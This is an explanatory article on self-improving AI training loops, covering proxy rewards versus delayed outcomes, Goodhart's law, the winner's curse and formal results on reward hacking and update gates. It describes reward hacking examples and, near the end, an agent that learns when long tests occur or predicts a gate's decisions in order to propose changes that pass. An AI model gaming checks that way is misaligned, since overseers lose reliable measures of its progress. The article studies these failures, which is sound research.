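# Fast proxy rewards and delayed outcomes in self-improving training loops

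## The training loop and its two measures of success

A self-improving training loop changes an AI system or its training, scores the result, keeps the change if the score is good enough, and starts again from the version it kept. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on earlier ones. "Better" always means better according to some evaluator, a point that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, stresses. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of tests, another AI model or a person.

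A useful evaluator also has to be quick. A loop that gets its scores in minutes can try hundreds of changes in a few days. But it often takes weeks or months to see whether a change has the results developers want, such as a model that is still ahead after full training, speeds up later research, or serves its users well. Many loops therefore select changes using a proxy reward, a score that takes little time and compute and is used in place of a slower outcome measure. Researchers have used proofs, controlled experiments and data from deployed services to study how the two measures diverge under repeated selection and how to combine them.

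### One turn of the loop

A small example is autoresearch, a system in which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy set an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) applied a version of this loop to small models of drug-like molecules, proteins and English text. In each turn, the agent reviews the current design and earlier results, makes one change to the training script, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on data kept out of training. The agent keeps the change if the error falls and undoes it otherwise. It repeats this about 100 times per run. The agent may edit only the training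 script, so it cannot make the test easier or the training longer.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large bodies of text. Each round starts from the same untouched baseline instead of building directly on the last winner. Eight agents work in parallel, and one of them repeats the baseline to show how much scores vary by chance. The next round receives a revised set of instructions about what to try.

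Many systems put one loop inside another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe such a system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Its inner loop does the task: a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a budget in dollars, edits the code until the money runs out, and hands in one solution. The outer loop works on the research agent itself. A second agent rewrites its code, and the system then runs the new version on a whole set of tasks and computes a grade:

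g(a) = (1/T) × [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)]

Here a is the research agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r(x) is a hidden score for the solution the agent submitted for that task. If a rewrite's grade beats the best so far, the outer loop edits that rewrite next. In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The word "policy" can mean something different in each loop. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, the policy is how the model behaves in each situation. An outer loop selects a training policy, which is a plan for how to train or modify a system, including its data, rewards, settings and code. A chatbot's tendency to flatter people is part of its policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, while the decision to reward it for users' approval is part of the training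 policy. Mistakes can enter at either level, so the outer loop can still pick a bad plan when the inner loop trains the model flawlessly on the reward it has.

### An hourly score and a monthly outcome

Suppose a company lets an outer agent choose training plans for an assistant that helps people write software. The agent proposes a plan, and an inner loop trains a copy of the assistant on it and returns a test score within an hour. The company learns how useful the assistant is to its users only after a month. The test score is the proxy reward, and the assistant's usefulness over that month is the outcome measure. The horizon is how long the company follows a plan's results before judging it, which here is one hour. A longer horizon would let the company judge each plan more accurately, but it would have time to try fewer plans.

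Anthropic has run something close to this. In August 2026, its automated researchers searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a target model for about 30 minutes and kept the ones that worked best, according to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. They improved the model's results on all ten of the study's tests for specific kinds of misbehaviour. According to the study, the method works only as far as the tests reflect the behaviour that people want.

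When they do not, the result can be reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without serving the intended goal, or while harming it. For example, the company's outer agent might find a plan that drills the assistant on questions much like those in the test, which raises the score without improving the software. To look for reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code in isolation, then put the pieces into real training programs and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

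Goodhart's law is the wider observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. This can happen without scheming or an exploit, just by picking the highest score from a large enough pool of candidates. *The Little Scientist* (2026) demonstrates this on a genomics task, using 114 independent solutions from an AI agent, each scored on a quick proxy and on the full benchmark. The two scores moved together for most of the solutions, but the one with the highest proxy score was pathological. As a result, the more solutions the experimenters drew before picking the one with the highest proxy score, the worse their pick did on the benchmark. In a second pool of 83 solutions, none of them pathological, the pick's benchmark score rose with more draws and then levelled off. Because the decline depended on one bad candidate, the experiment is weak evidence of how often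 this failure happens, but it does show that the failure can occur in a single round of selection.

The usual check is a held-out evaluation, which uses tasks or data that the system under selection could not see or optimise for. A test can be hidden from one part of the loop but not another. In AIDE², the research agent in the inner loop cannot see the grade, but the outer loop selects on it, so the winning grade is no longer a clean measurement of the winner. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks that had not been used for selection. Hiding a test also does not make it a measure of outcomes. The software company could write a new secret test every hour and still learn nothing about how useful the assistant is a month later.

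### Three ways for a fast score to mislead

A proxy can measure the wrong thing, measure the right thing too early, or measure it with error. People often treat these as a single problem called Goodhart's law, and I think this confusion is harmful because each needs a different fix.

The first problem is that the test may measure the wrong thing. The company's test might consist of short puzzles while its customers need help with large projects. Adding more puzzles or waiting longer before setting them would not help. Shi and colleagues met this problem in a contest on logical puzzles, where their loop could see both an internal test score and its score on the contest's public leaderboard. For two rounds both scores rose together, from about 0.80 to 0.84. In the third round the internal score jumped to 0.93, but the leaderboard score reached only 0.85. Much of the jump came from one weak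 category of puzzle, where the internal score rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. When the loop later gave that category less weight, the internal score on it fell but the leaderboard score did not. The category was not what held the model back, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. However, the evidence comes from a single campaign, and the leaderboard is only a loose substitute for a real outcome because it is itself a quick test that the loop consulted between rounds.

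Early scores can mislead because one training plan may bring fast gains and then stall, while another starts slowly and ends ahead. Wijaya trained 20 model designs for five minutes and again for two hours, using the same measure of error both times. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Large differences between designs mostly remained after the longer training, but small ones often did not. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since two identical training runs rarely end with identical scores. *RingMoClaw* (2026), which describes a system of research agents for satellite and aerial images, reports a correlation of 0.64 between gains after five minutes and gains after full training. All five candidates that looked harmful after five minutes were harmful in the end, and only one other candidate was. Early scores seem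 better for rejecting bad plans than for finding the best one. But two hours is 24 times as long as five minutes, whereas a month is about 720 times as long as an hour, and neither experiment measured agreement across a gap that large.

Even a well-timed test with the right kind of questions can mismeasure progress if it has too few of them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per round, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current version. With a test of 16 questions, the final version's score on that test exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The highest-scoring rewrite is likely to have benefited from luck on those particular questions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A larger test reduces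 the exaggeration, but it did not reliably lead to better choices. Real gains grew with test size on a task of sorting questions by type, but not on school mathematics.

### What repetition and delay add

Repetition can make each of these problems worse, because each accepted change is the starting point for the next. A plan that fits the company's puzzles a little too closely can lead to another that fits them even more closely. Over many rounds, a preference for plans that start fast can fill the assistant's training with shortcuts that stop helping after a day. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can raise a time-limited score at every step while the true score falls.

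Measurement error can give a worse version a lucky high score, and the loop then builds on that version. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements on the version they were meant to replace, so there were many harmful changes that a noisy test could accept. The damage may not keep growing if the loop reuses the same questions, because a version accepted by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat. That may block some harmful changes, and perhaps some good ones too. Hu and Tang saw real performance decline in some exploratory runs, but the decline did not recur in their preregistered runs.

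The delay determines how long this can continue before anyone notices. If the company's outer agent tests one plan an hour, it will have tested about 720 by the time the first month's outcome arrives. At the AIDE² run's acceptance rate of seven in 99, it will have accepted about 50 changes, each built on the last, and the outcome will be for a version far behind the current one. If that outcome is bad, the company must work out which later changes share the fault or discard them all. Waiting a month before every choice would avoid this problem but allow only twelve choices a year. Blended objectives, which include the outcome as part of the score, are one attempt at a compromise.

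Large models make the choice harder because even the proxy is slow. Shi and colleagues contrast experiments on small models, where feedback arrives within minutes and repeats are inexpensive, with their own work on a 30-billion-parameter model, where feedback takes hours or days. A researcher can run a small-model experiment ten times and average out the effects of chance, but each repeat on a large model uses up a training run that could have tested another idea.

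### From proofs to test scores

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only under a much stricter condition than a good score. The program starts with a description of its own code, its hardware, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. It searches through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them, and makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so immediately gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

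The utility in question typically covers the machine's whole remaining life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value. The horizon, in other words, is as long as it can be. Leaving the code alone also has a value in this calculation, since the unchanged program could go on searching and find something better later. A rewrite must beat that prospect too, which is why the machine does not simply grab the first small gain.

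If its assumptions about the world are true, such a machine would not accept a rewrite because of a short-lived early gain or a lucky test result. A badly chosen utility function would still be a problem, since proving that a rewrite increases reward does not show that the reward is worth having. The proof requirement is also a serious limitation, because the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that a realistic machine would also have to find the proof within its limits of time and memory.

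Proofs of this kind are infeasible for most practical changes to an AI system, so later designs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, accept changes based on test results instead. This lets them try almost any change, but they can't guarantee that an accepted change is an improvement.

AI laboratories now use agents for parts of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. Their success rate at launching training runs was 35%. People at OpenAI still largely choose what to keep. In an earlier report of the same name, from September, OpenAI wrote that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

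## What has been proved about selecting on a proxy

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose a loop tries ten changes to a model, runs a quick test on each and keeps the one with the highest score. Call a change's true value V and its score U, and suppose that

U = V + noise

where V and the noise are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score then averages about 2.18, while the winner's true value averages about 1.09. Half the apparent gain is luck.

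The figures come from a short calculation. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. U combines two independent sources of variation, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41, and 1.54 × 1.41 gives 2.18. The best estimate of V from an observed score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(noise)]

which is u/2 here because the two variances are equal. A perfect test would have found a change worth 1.54 on average, so noise makes the loop choose worse changes as well as overrate them. Trying 1,000 changes instead of ten would raise the winning score to about 4.58 and the winner's true value to about 2.29. The exaggeration grows with the size of the pool, but so does the real gain.

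*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this the easiest kind of proxy failure to correct. Someone who knows how noisy the test is can shrink every score towards the average, in this case by halving it. Halving keeps the ten changes in the same order, but it can reverse the decision to accept the winner. If the current version has a known value of 1.5, a new version that scores 2.2 looks better, but its corrected estimate is only 1.1.

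### When the errors are larger or less random

Real errors need not be independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be normal but correlated. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. If a loop keeps only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal among them is approximately

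[(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)] × m

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the same one half as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising with the threshold as long as the goal varies more than the error, while the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving candidates shrinks to zero. They call this "benign" Goodhart. Once every survivor has an excellent score, the remaining differences in score are little help in identifying the best survivor, but the survivors as a group still improve as the threshold rises.

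According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the correlation also fades very slowly when the error is independent of the goal. It stays useful until the selected fraction falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If ε is 1/3, that fraction is about the top 1%.

If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones almost never occur. Under a power law, huge values are rare but not negligible, so the highest scores tend to belong to candidates with huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation among the top candidates can turn negative, meaning that higher scores go with worse results. By their rule of thumb for such cases, if the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than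 the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits compare strict selection with looser selection, not with no selection. If the error is independent of the true value, picking the top scorer is never worse on average than picking at random, whatever the error's distribution, because a higher true value can only raise a candidate's score and its chance of being picked. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors favour bad candidates, as they did with the pathological solution in the genomics experiment.

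In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is a positive number averaging 1, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. So a developer who knows the overall correlation and the size of the largest errors still can't tell whether hard selection is safe, because that also depends on which candidates have the large errors.

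### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Selecting on a proxy U that equals the goal V plus noise is the "regressional" variant. It is unavoidable with any inexact measure, because selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors.

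In the "extremal" variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and outcome no longer holds. One cause is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looked straight over the observed range. Another is a real change in that relationship. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so damage at the highest readings is worse than the readings suggest. *Embedded Agency* notes that this problem is harder to anticipate than noise, because it doesn't show up in typical cases. Shrinking the scores won't help if the developer estimated the size of the errors on typical cases.

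"Causal" Goodhart occurs when someone optimises a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned reward models, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The same can happen with early scores. Good designs may learn quickly, but a change that only speeds up the first five minutes of training doesn't make a design good.

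The "adversarial" variant requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The 2022 study of reward models excluded this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate their proxies strategically. It warned that its fitted curves might fail for models that could.

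The variants often occur together, and they may appear in sequence as a loop runs. At first, the loop mostly selects candidates that scored well by luck. After many rounds, its candidates may be unlike anything the test's designers anticipated, and by then its agent has also seen which kinds of change raise the test score.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked in principle

A developer might hope to find a proxy simple enough to use and still safe to optimise as hard as one likes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this hope precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

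J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they disagree about which of two policies is better. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a plan that is worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

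The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days is worth 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the attic plan higher, although the kitchen plan is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the simplest version of the argument, the agent chooses at random, at the start, between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. If some third policy is worth as much as a 30% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but as much as a 50% chance under the true reward, then a 40% chance beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the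 true reward. Avoiding every such reversal requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random, does not remove the problem.

By contrast, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof constructs this proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that were ranked differently tie, just before their order would reverse.

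The impossibility result does not apply to an outer loop that compares 20 training plans, because the loop chooses from a finite set. Some unhackable proxy exists for such a set, but the proxy the loop actually uses may still be hackable. Wijaya's five-minute score was hackable by this definition, since the ranking of at least one pair of designs reversed after longer training, but it was still useful.

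Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as arguably too strict. It treats a tiny disagreement between the proxy and the true reward the same as a disastrous one. It also counts cases where the proxy fails to reward excellent behaviour that the agent would never have found. For example, a proxy for washing dishes could count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which a dishwashing robot is unlikely to do. Showing that a proxy is hackable therefore establishes that a harmful change in behaviour is possible, but gives little indication of whether training will produce it.

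### A proxy that works near familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to how people choose proxies. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

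In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human-driven ones. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. Training on speed alone teaches the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block the ramps, so the correlation under human driving contained no information about this behavior.

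The definition leads to a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus one.

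Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If the situations and actions the new policy produces are on average twice as common as under the base policy, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.5. If they are on average five times as common, χ² is 4 and the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out harm. The bound does not cover a policy that does something the base policy never did.

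Laidlaw and colleagues used the bound to design a training method that rewards proxy gains and penalises distance from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the base policy's true reward was −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while adding the penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. Training with the penalty also improved on the base policy in simulations of glucose control, a pandemic and a small tomato garden, and in training a language model. But the pandemic result remained far below what training on the true reward achieved. The published figures use the penalty strength that worked best in each setting, which a developer without access to the true reward could not choose as well.

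How well a penalty works depends on what it measures. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in the choice of action. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy by that measure, but over time it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also counted the states the policy reached was more effective.

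In a self-improving training loop, the natural counterpart of a base policy is the set of training plans on which the proxy has been checked against the outcome. A loop that always builds on its last winner moves further from that set each round, even if each step is small. The correlation measured at the start then no longer describes the plans the loop is producing, so it has to be measured again.

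### Means rewarded as ends

A proxy can fail badly even when an agent stays close to familiar behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for a useful intermediate step can lead an optimal agent to stay at that step forever.

Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, which costs 1 (a reward of −1). From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The right policy is always to move. It earns an average of

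ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.97.

Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal +5 instead of −1, since reaching it is a sign of progress. A policy of always moving then earns about 1.03 per step on the proxy, because the agent spends nearly all its time in the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to go there and never leave, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, the same happens whenever the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

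Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. They call a proxy conflated if it mixes the true reward with the long-run value of being in each state. An agent that is optimal for a conflated proxy stays at the instrumental goal once M is large enough and ε small enough, however small the share of value in the mixture. They also show that the mixture can arise unintentionally when people compare two short clips of behaviour. People may prefer the clip that puts the agent in a more promising position, and a standard method of learning rewards from such choices counts the value of that position as reward already earned.

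The result requires that the best states be hard to revisit and that some promising but unrewarding state be easy to remain in. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder because its learned reward function rewarded getting close to a key. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too narrow for real systems.

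Progress can still be a useful signal if the agent is rewarded for changes in value. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. In effect, the agent gains credit when it moves forward and loses it when it moves back, so waiting halfway earns nothing extra. An outer loop that repeatedly rewards quick early learning lacks this safeguard. It can keep producing plans that start well, which is one source of short-horizon bias, the preference for training settings that look best early on.

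### How much a fixed proxy would have to contain

In later work, the same researchers ask how much a proxy must contain about human preferences to be safe for a very capable agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy must contain at least

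D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. D grows as good outcomes become rarer among those an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. The division by p reflects the need for alternatives: if the agent can rarely achieve any given safe outcome, the proxy must identify many of them.

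Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, arbitrary goals lead to a value of about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is modest for a training dataset. Marklund and colleagues imagine having to specify millions or billions of outcomes, which take the form of terabytes of logs from a coding agent. The bound would reach that size only if safe logs were extraordinarily rare among possible logs.

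The main theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences have much more structure than that. An extension of the theorem covers groups of similar outcomes, but an agent still can't generalise from one group to the next.

Weaker optimisation can avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on doing nothing, provided that some ordinary starting policies are better than others and the pressure to maximise the proxy is limited. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists, but a developer would still have to find it.

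### Errors that speed up learning

A proxy can also be wrong in ways that do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn above-average reward. In the simplest case, the tendency to produce an output y grows at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is the current probability of y and r(y) its reward. An output's probability therefore matters as much as its quality.

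Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has probability 0.001, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has probability 0.1, and every other answer earns −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's growth rate is 0.16, and the best answer's is 0.0018, about 90 times smaller. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has only a slight advantage, and learning nearly stops.

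Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the delay, so training on it reaches the best answer sooner than training on the true reward. Such a proxy may well be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it can rank the mediocre answer below truly worse ones. Its error still helps this model at this stage of training. An error can also be merely harmless, such as a wrong reward for an output the model almost never produces.

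The proof assumes a simplified model, a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success let it learn both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

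They also used the theory to try to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with actual results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory explains why counting a proxy's mistakes is a poor way to judge it, but does not yet provide a reliable alternative.

### Can a program approve every good update?

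All of these results concern proxies that differ from the goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* studies an automated gate that tries to judge the goal itself. The paper represents an AI agent as a computer program. The gate receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish by accepting or rejecting q. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

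The paper's Theorem 1 shows that no gate can be both, even for a very simple goal. A program's true score is 1 if, on input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise its score is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and construct q as follows:

1. q obtains a copy of its own code, which a classical result called Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. q runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
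3. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and does not improve on p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and improves on p, so the gate is not complete.

Even a search program that only has to return one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one fails against a similar construction. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time also fails, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of coin tosses and calculate the gate's most likely answer. The bad candidate still exists if the gate's code is kept secret, although it is harder to build.

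Either guarantee is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A Gödel machine, which requires proof, is a more useful sound gate, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem also does not cover gates that consult a person, since a person is not a program of the required kind.

Theorem 3 recovers both guarantees by limiting what the gate has to judge. There are at most B candidates, each gets at most T steps to run, and generating each one also has a time limit. The gate can then run them all and return one that beats the current program within T steps, if there is one. The self-referring trick no longer works because q would have to run the gate, whose search takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

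These guarantees cover only the score within the time limit, and they assume that the gate can compute that score exactly. A test that samples questions at random or depends on how users respond would bring back measurement error.

### A loop that improves its score and gets worse

Proposition 2 of the same paper shows what the time limit can hide. It describes a series of programs, p₀ to p_k, that face 2k tasks. At each update, one slow but correct answer becomes fast, and another slow but correct answer becomes wrong. For k = 3 there are six tasks:

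| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that perfectly measures the time-limited score accepts all three updates, which raise that score from 0 to 3 but lower the true score from 6 to 3. The gate counts a slow correct answer as a failure, so it can't detect the loss when an update makes that answer wrong. The example involves no noise, no deception and no program that refers to itself.

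The paper's remedy is to keep the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally retest with a longer one. If the longer limit gives the slow answers time to finish, the loop can measure the table's last column. Here the program loses one task per round, so a long test every two rounds would catch the problem after two losses. The loop would also have to keep its old versions so that it could undo the decline.

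It is an open question how well this works when the source of proposals adapts to the schedule. An agent that learned that a long test came every tenth round could propose changes that look good in that round and lose the gains afterwards. Unpredictable timing would make this harder. But the construction behind Proposition 2 works for any fixed time limit, so harm could also appear after the longer test ends, such as a loss that appears after a month when the test lasts a week.

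### How much the worst cases matter in practice

*The Self-Improvement Problem* states that its impossibility theorems concern gates that must work for every possible program and every source of proposals. They don't rule out self-improvement, or a good gate for a narrower setting. Most working loops already have time limits and a finite number of candidates, so Theorem 3 applies to them, and the exact self-referring program is not a practical threat. In a milder and more plausible version, an agent sees many decisions to accept or reject, learns to predict them, and proposes whatever will pass.

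Proposition 2 is closer to practice because it requires only a time limit and repetition. But it proves only that a harmful series of updates exists, and a loop might never find one. The likelihood of finding one depends on how early and late effects are related among the changes the loop proposes.

A positive correlation between them is not enough to make the loop safe, because most proposals may be no improvement at all, as in the later rounds of Hu and Tang's experiments. Suppose the average proposal lowers both the proxy and the true outcome by 1, each effect has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the effects is 0.3. A proposal that raises the proxy by 1 is two standard deviations above average. Its expected effect on the outcome is

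−1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4

The loop would accept this proposal and, on average, get worse. Selecting on the proxy is still better than choosing a proposal at random, but the selected proposal also has to be better than the current version. With these numbers, such a proposal helps on average only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. A related problem in medicine is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker associated with good health but still harms patients.

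Developers can estimate these quantities by tracking a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, for much longer than usual. Tracking only the accepted proposals would show whether they turned out well, but not whether selecting on the proxy had ruled out better ones. Developers also need to draw new samples as the loop runs. Early on, many changes may improve both the proxy and the outcome, but once the loop has made those, a larger share of the remaining changes that improve the proxy may worsen the outcome.

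## Ways of combining a fast proxy with a slow outcome

Once a loop has produced some delayed outcomes as well as proxy scores, its developers need a rule for using both. They can add the two measures or set a minimum for one of them. They can also predict the outcome from early measurements, revise that prediction as results come in, or train on the proxy and use another measure to choose what to keep.

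### The weighted sum

The simplest blended objective is

J = (1 − w)P + wY

where P is the proxy reward, Y is the outcome measure and w is the outcome weight, from 0 (proxy only) to 1 (outcome only). Its purpose is to stop a loop from accepting proxy gains that do more harm than they are worth. Suppose a change adds p to the proxy and takes c away from the outcome. J then changes by

(1 − w)p − wc

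and the loop refuses the change if this is negative, which happens when

w > p / (p + c)

If a change gains p = 0.3 on the proxy and loses c = 0.1 on the outcome, the loop rejects it only when the outcome's weight w is above 0.75. With equal weights, the loop would accept it, because the weighted proxy gain is 0.15 and the weighted outcome loss is only 0.05. The loop also needs w above 0.75 to accept the opposite change, which loses 0.3 on the proxy and gains 0.1 on the outcome.

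The threshold depends on the units. If the software company multiplied its test scores by ten, p would become 3 and the threshold for the same change would rise to about 0.97. A weight means little until developers put both measures on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation across past training plans. The threshold also rises as the loop gets better at raising the proxy. A later change that adds 0.9 to the proxy and does the same harm of 0.1 would be accepted at any weight below 0.9. So a fixed weight below 1 protects reliably only if there is a limit to how much one change can add to the proxy.

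Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, give the weighted sum a formal treatment for decisions about individual people, such as who should receive job training. They write the objective as the short-term reward plus λ times the long-term reward, so w = λ/(1 + λ), and a weight of 0.75 corresponds to λ = 3. The best rule is to treat a person whenever

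(1 − w) × (expected effect on P) + w × (expected effect on Y) > 0

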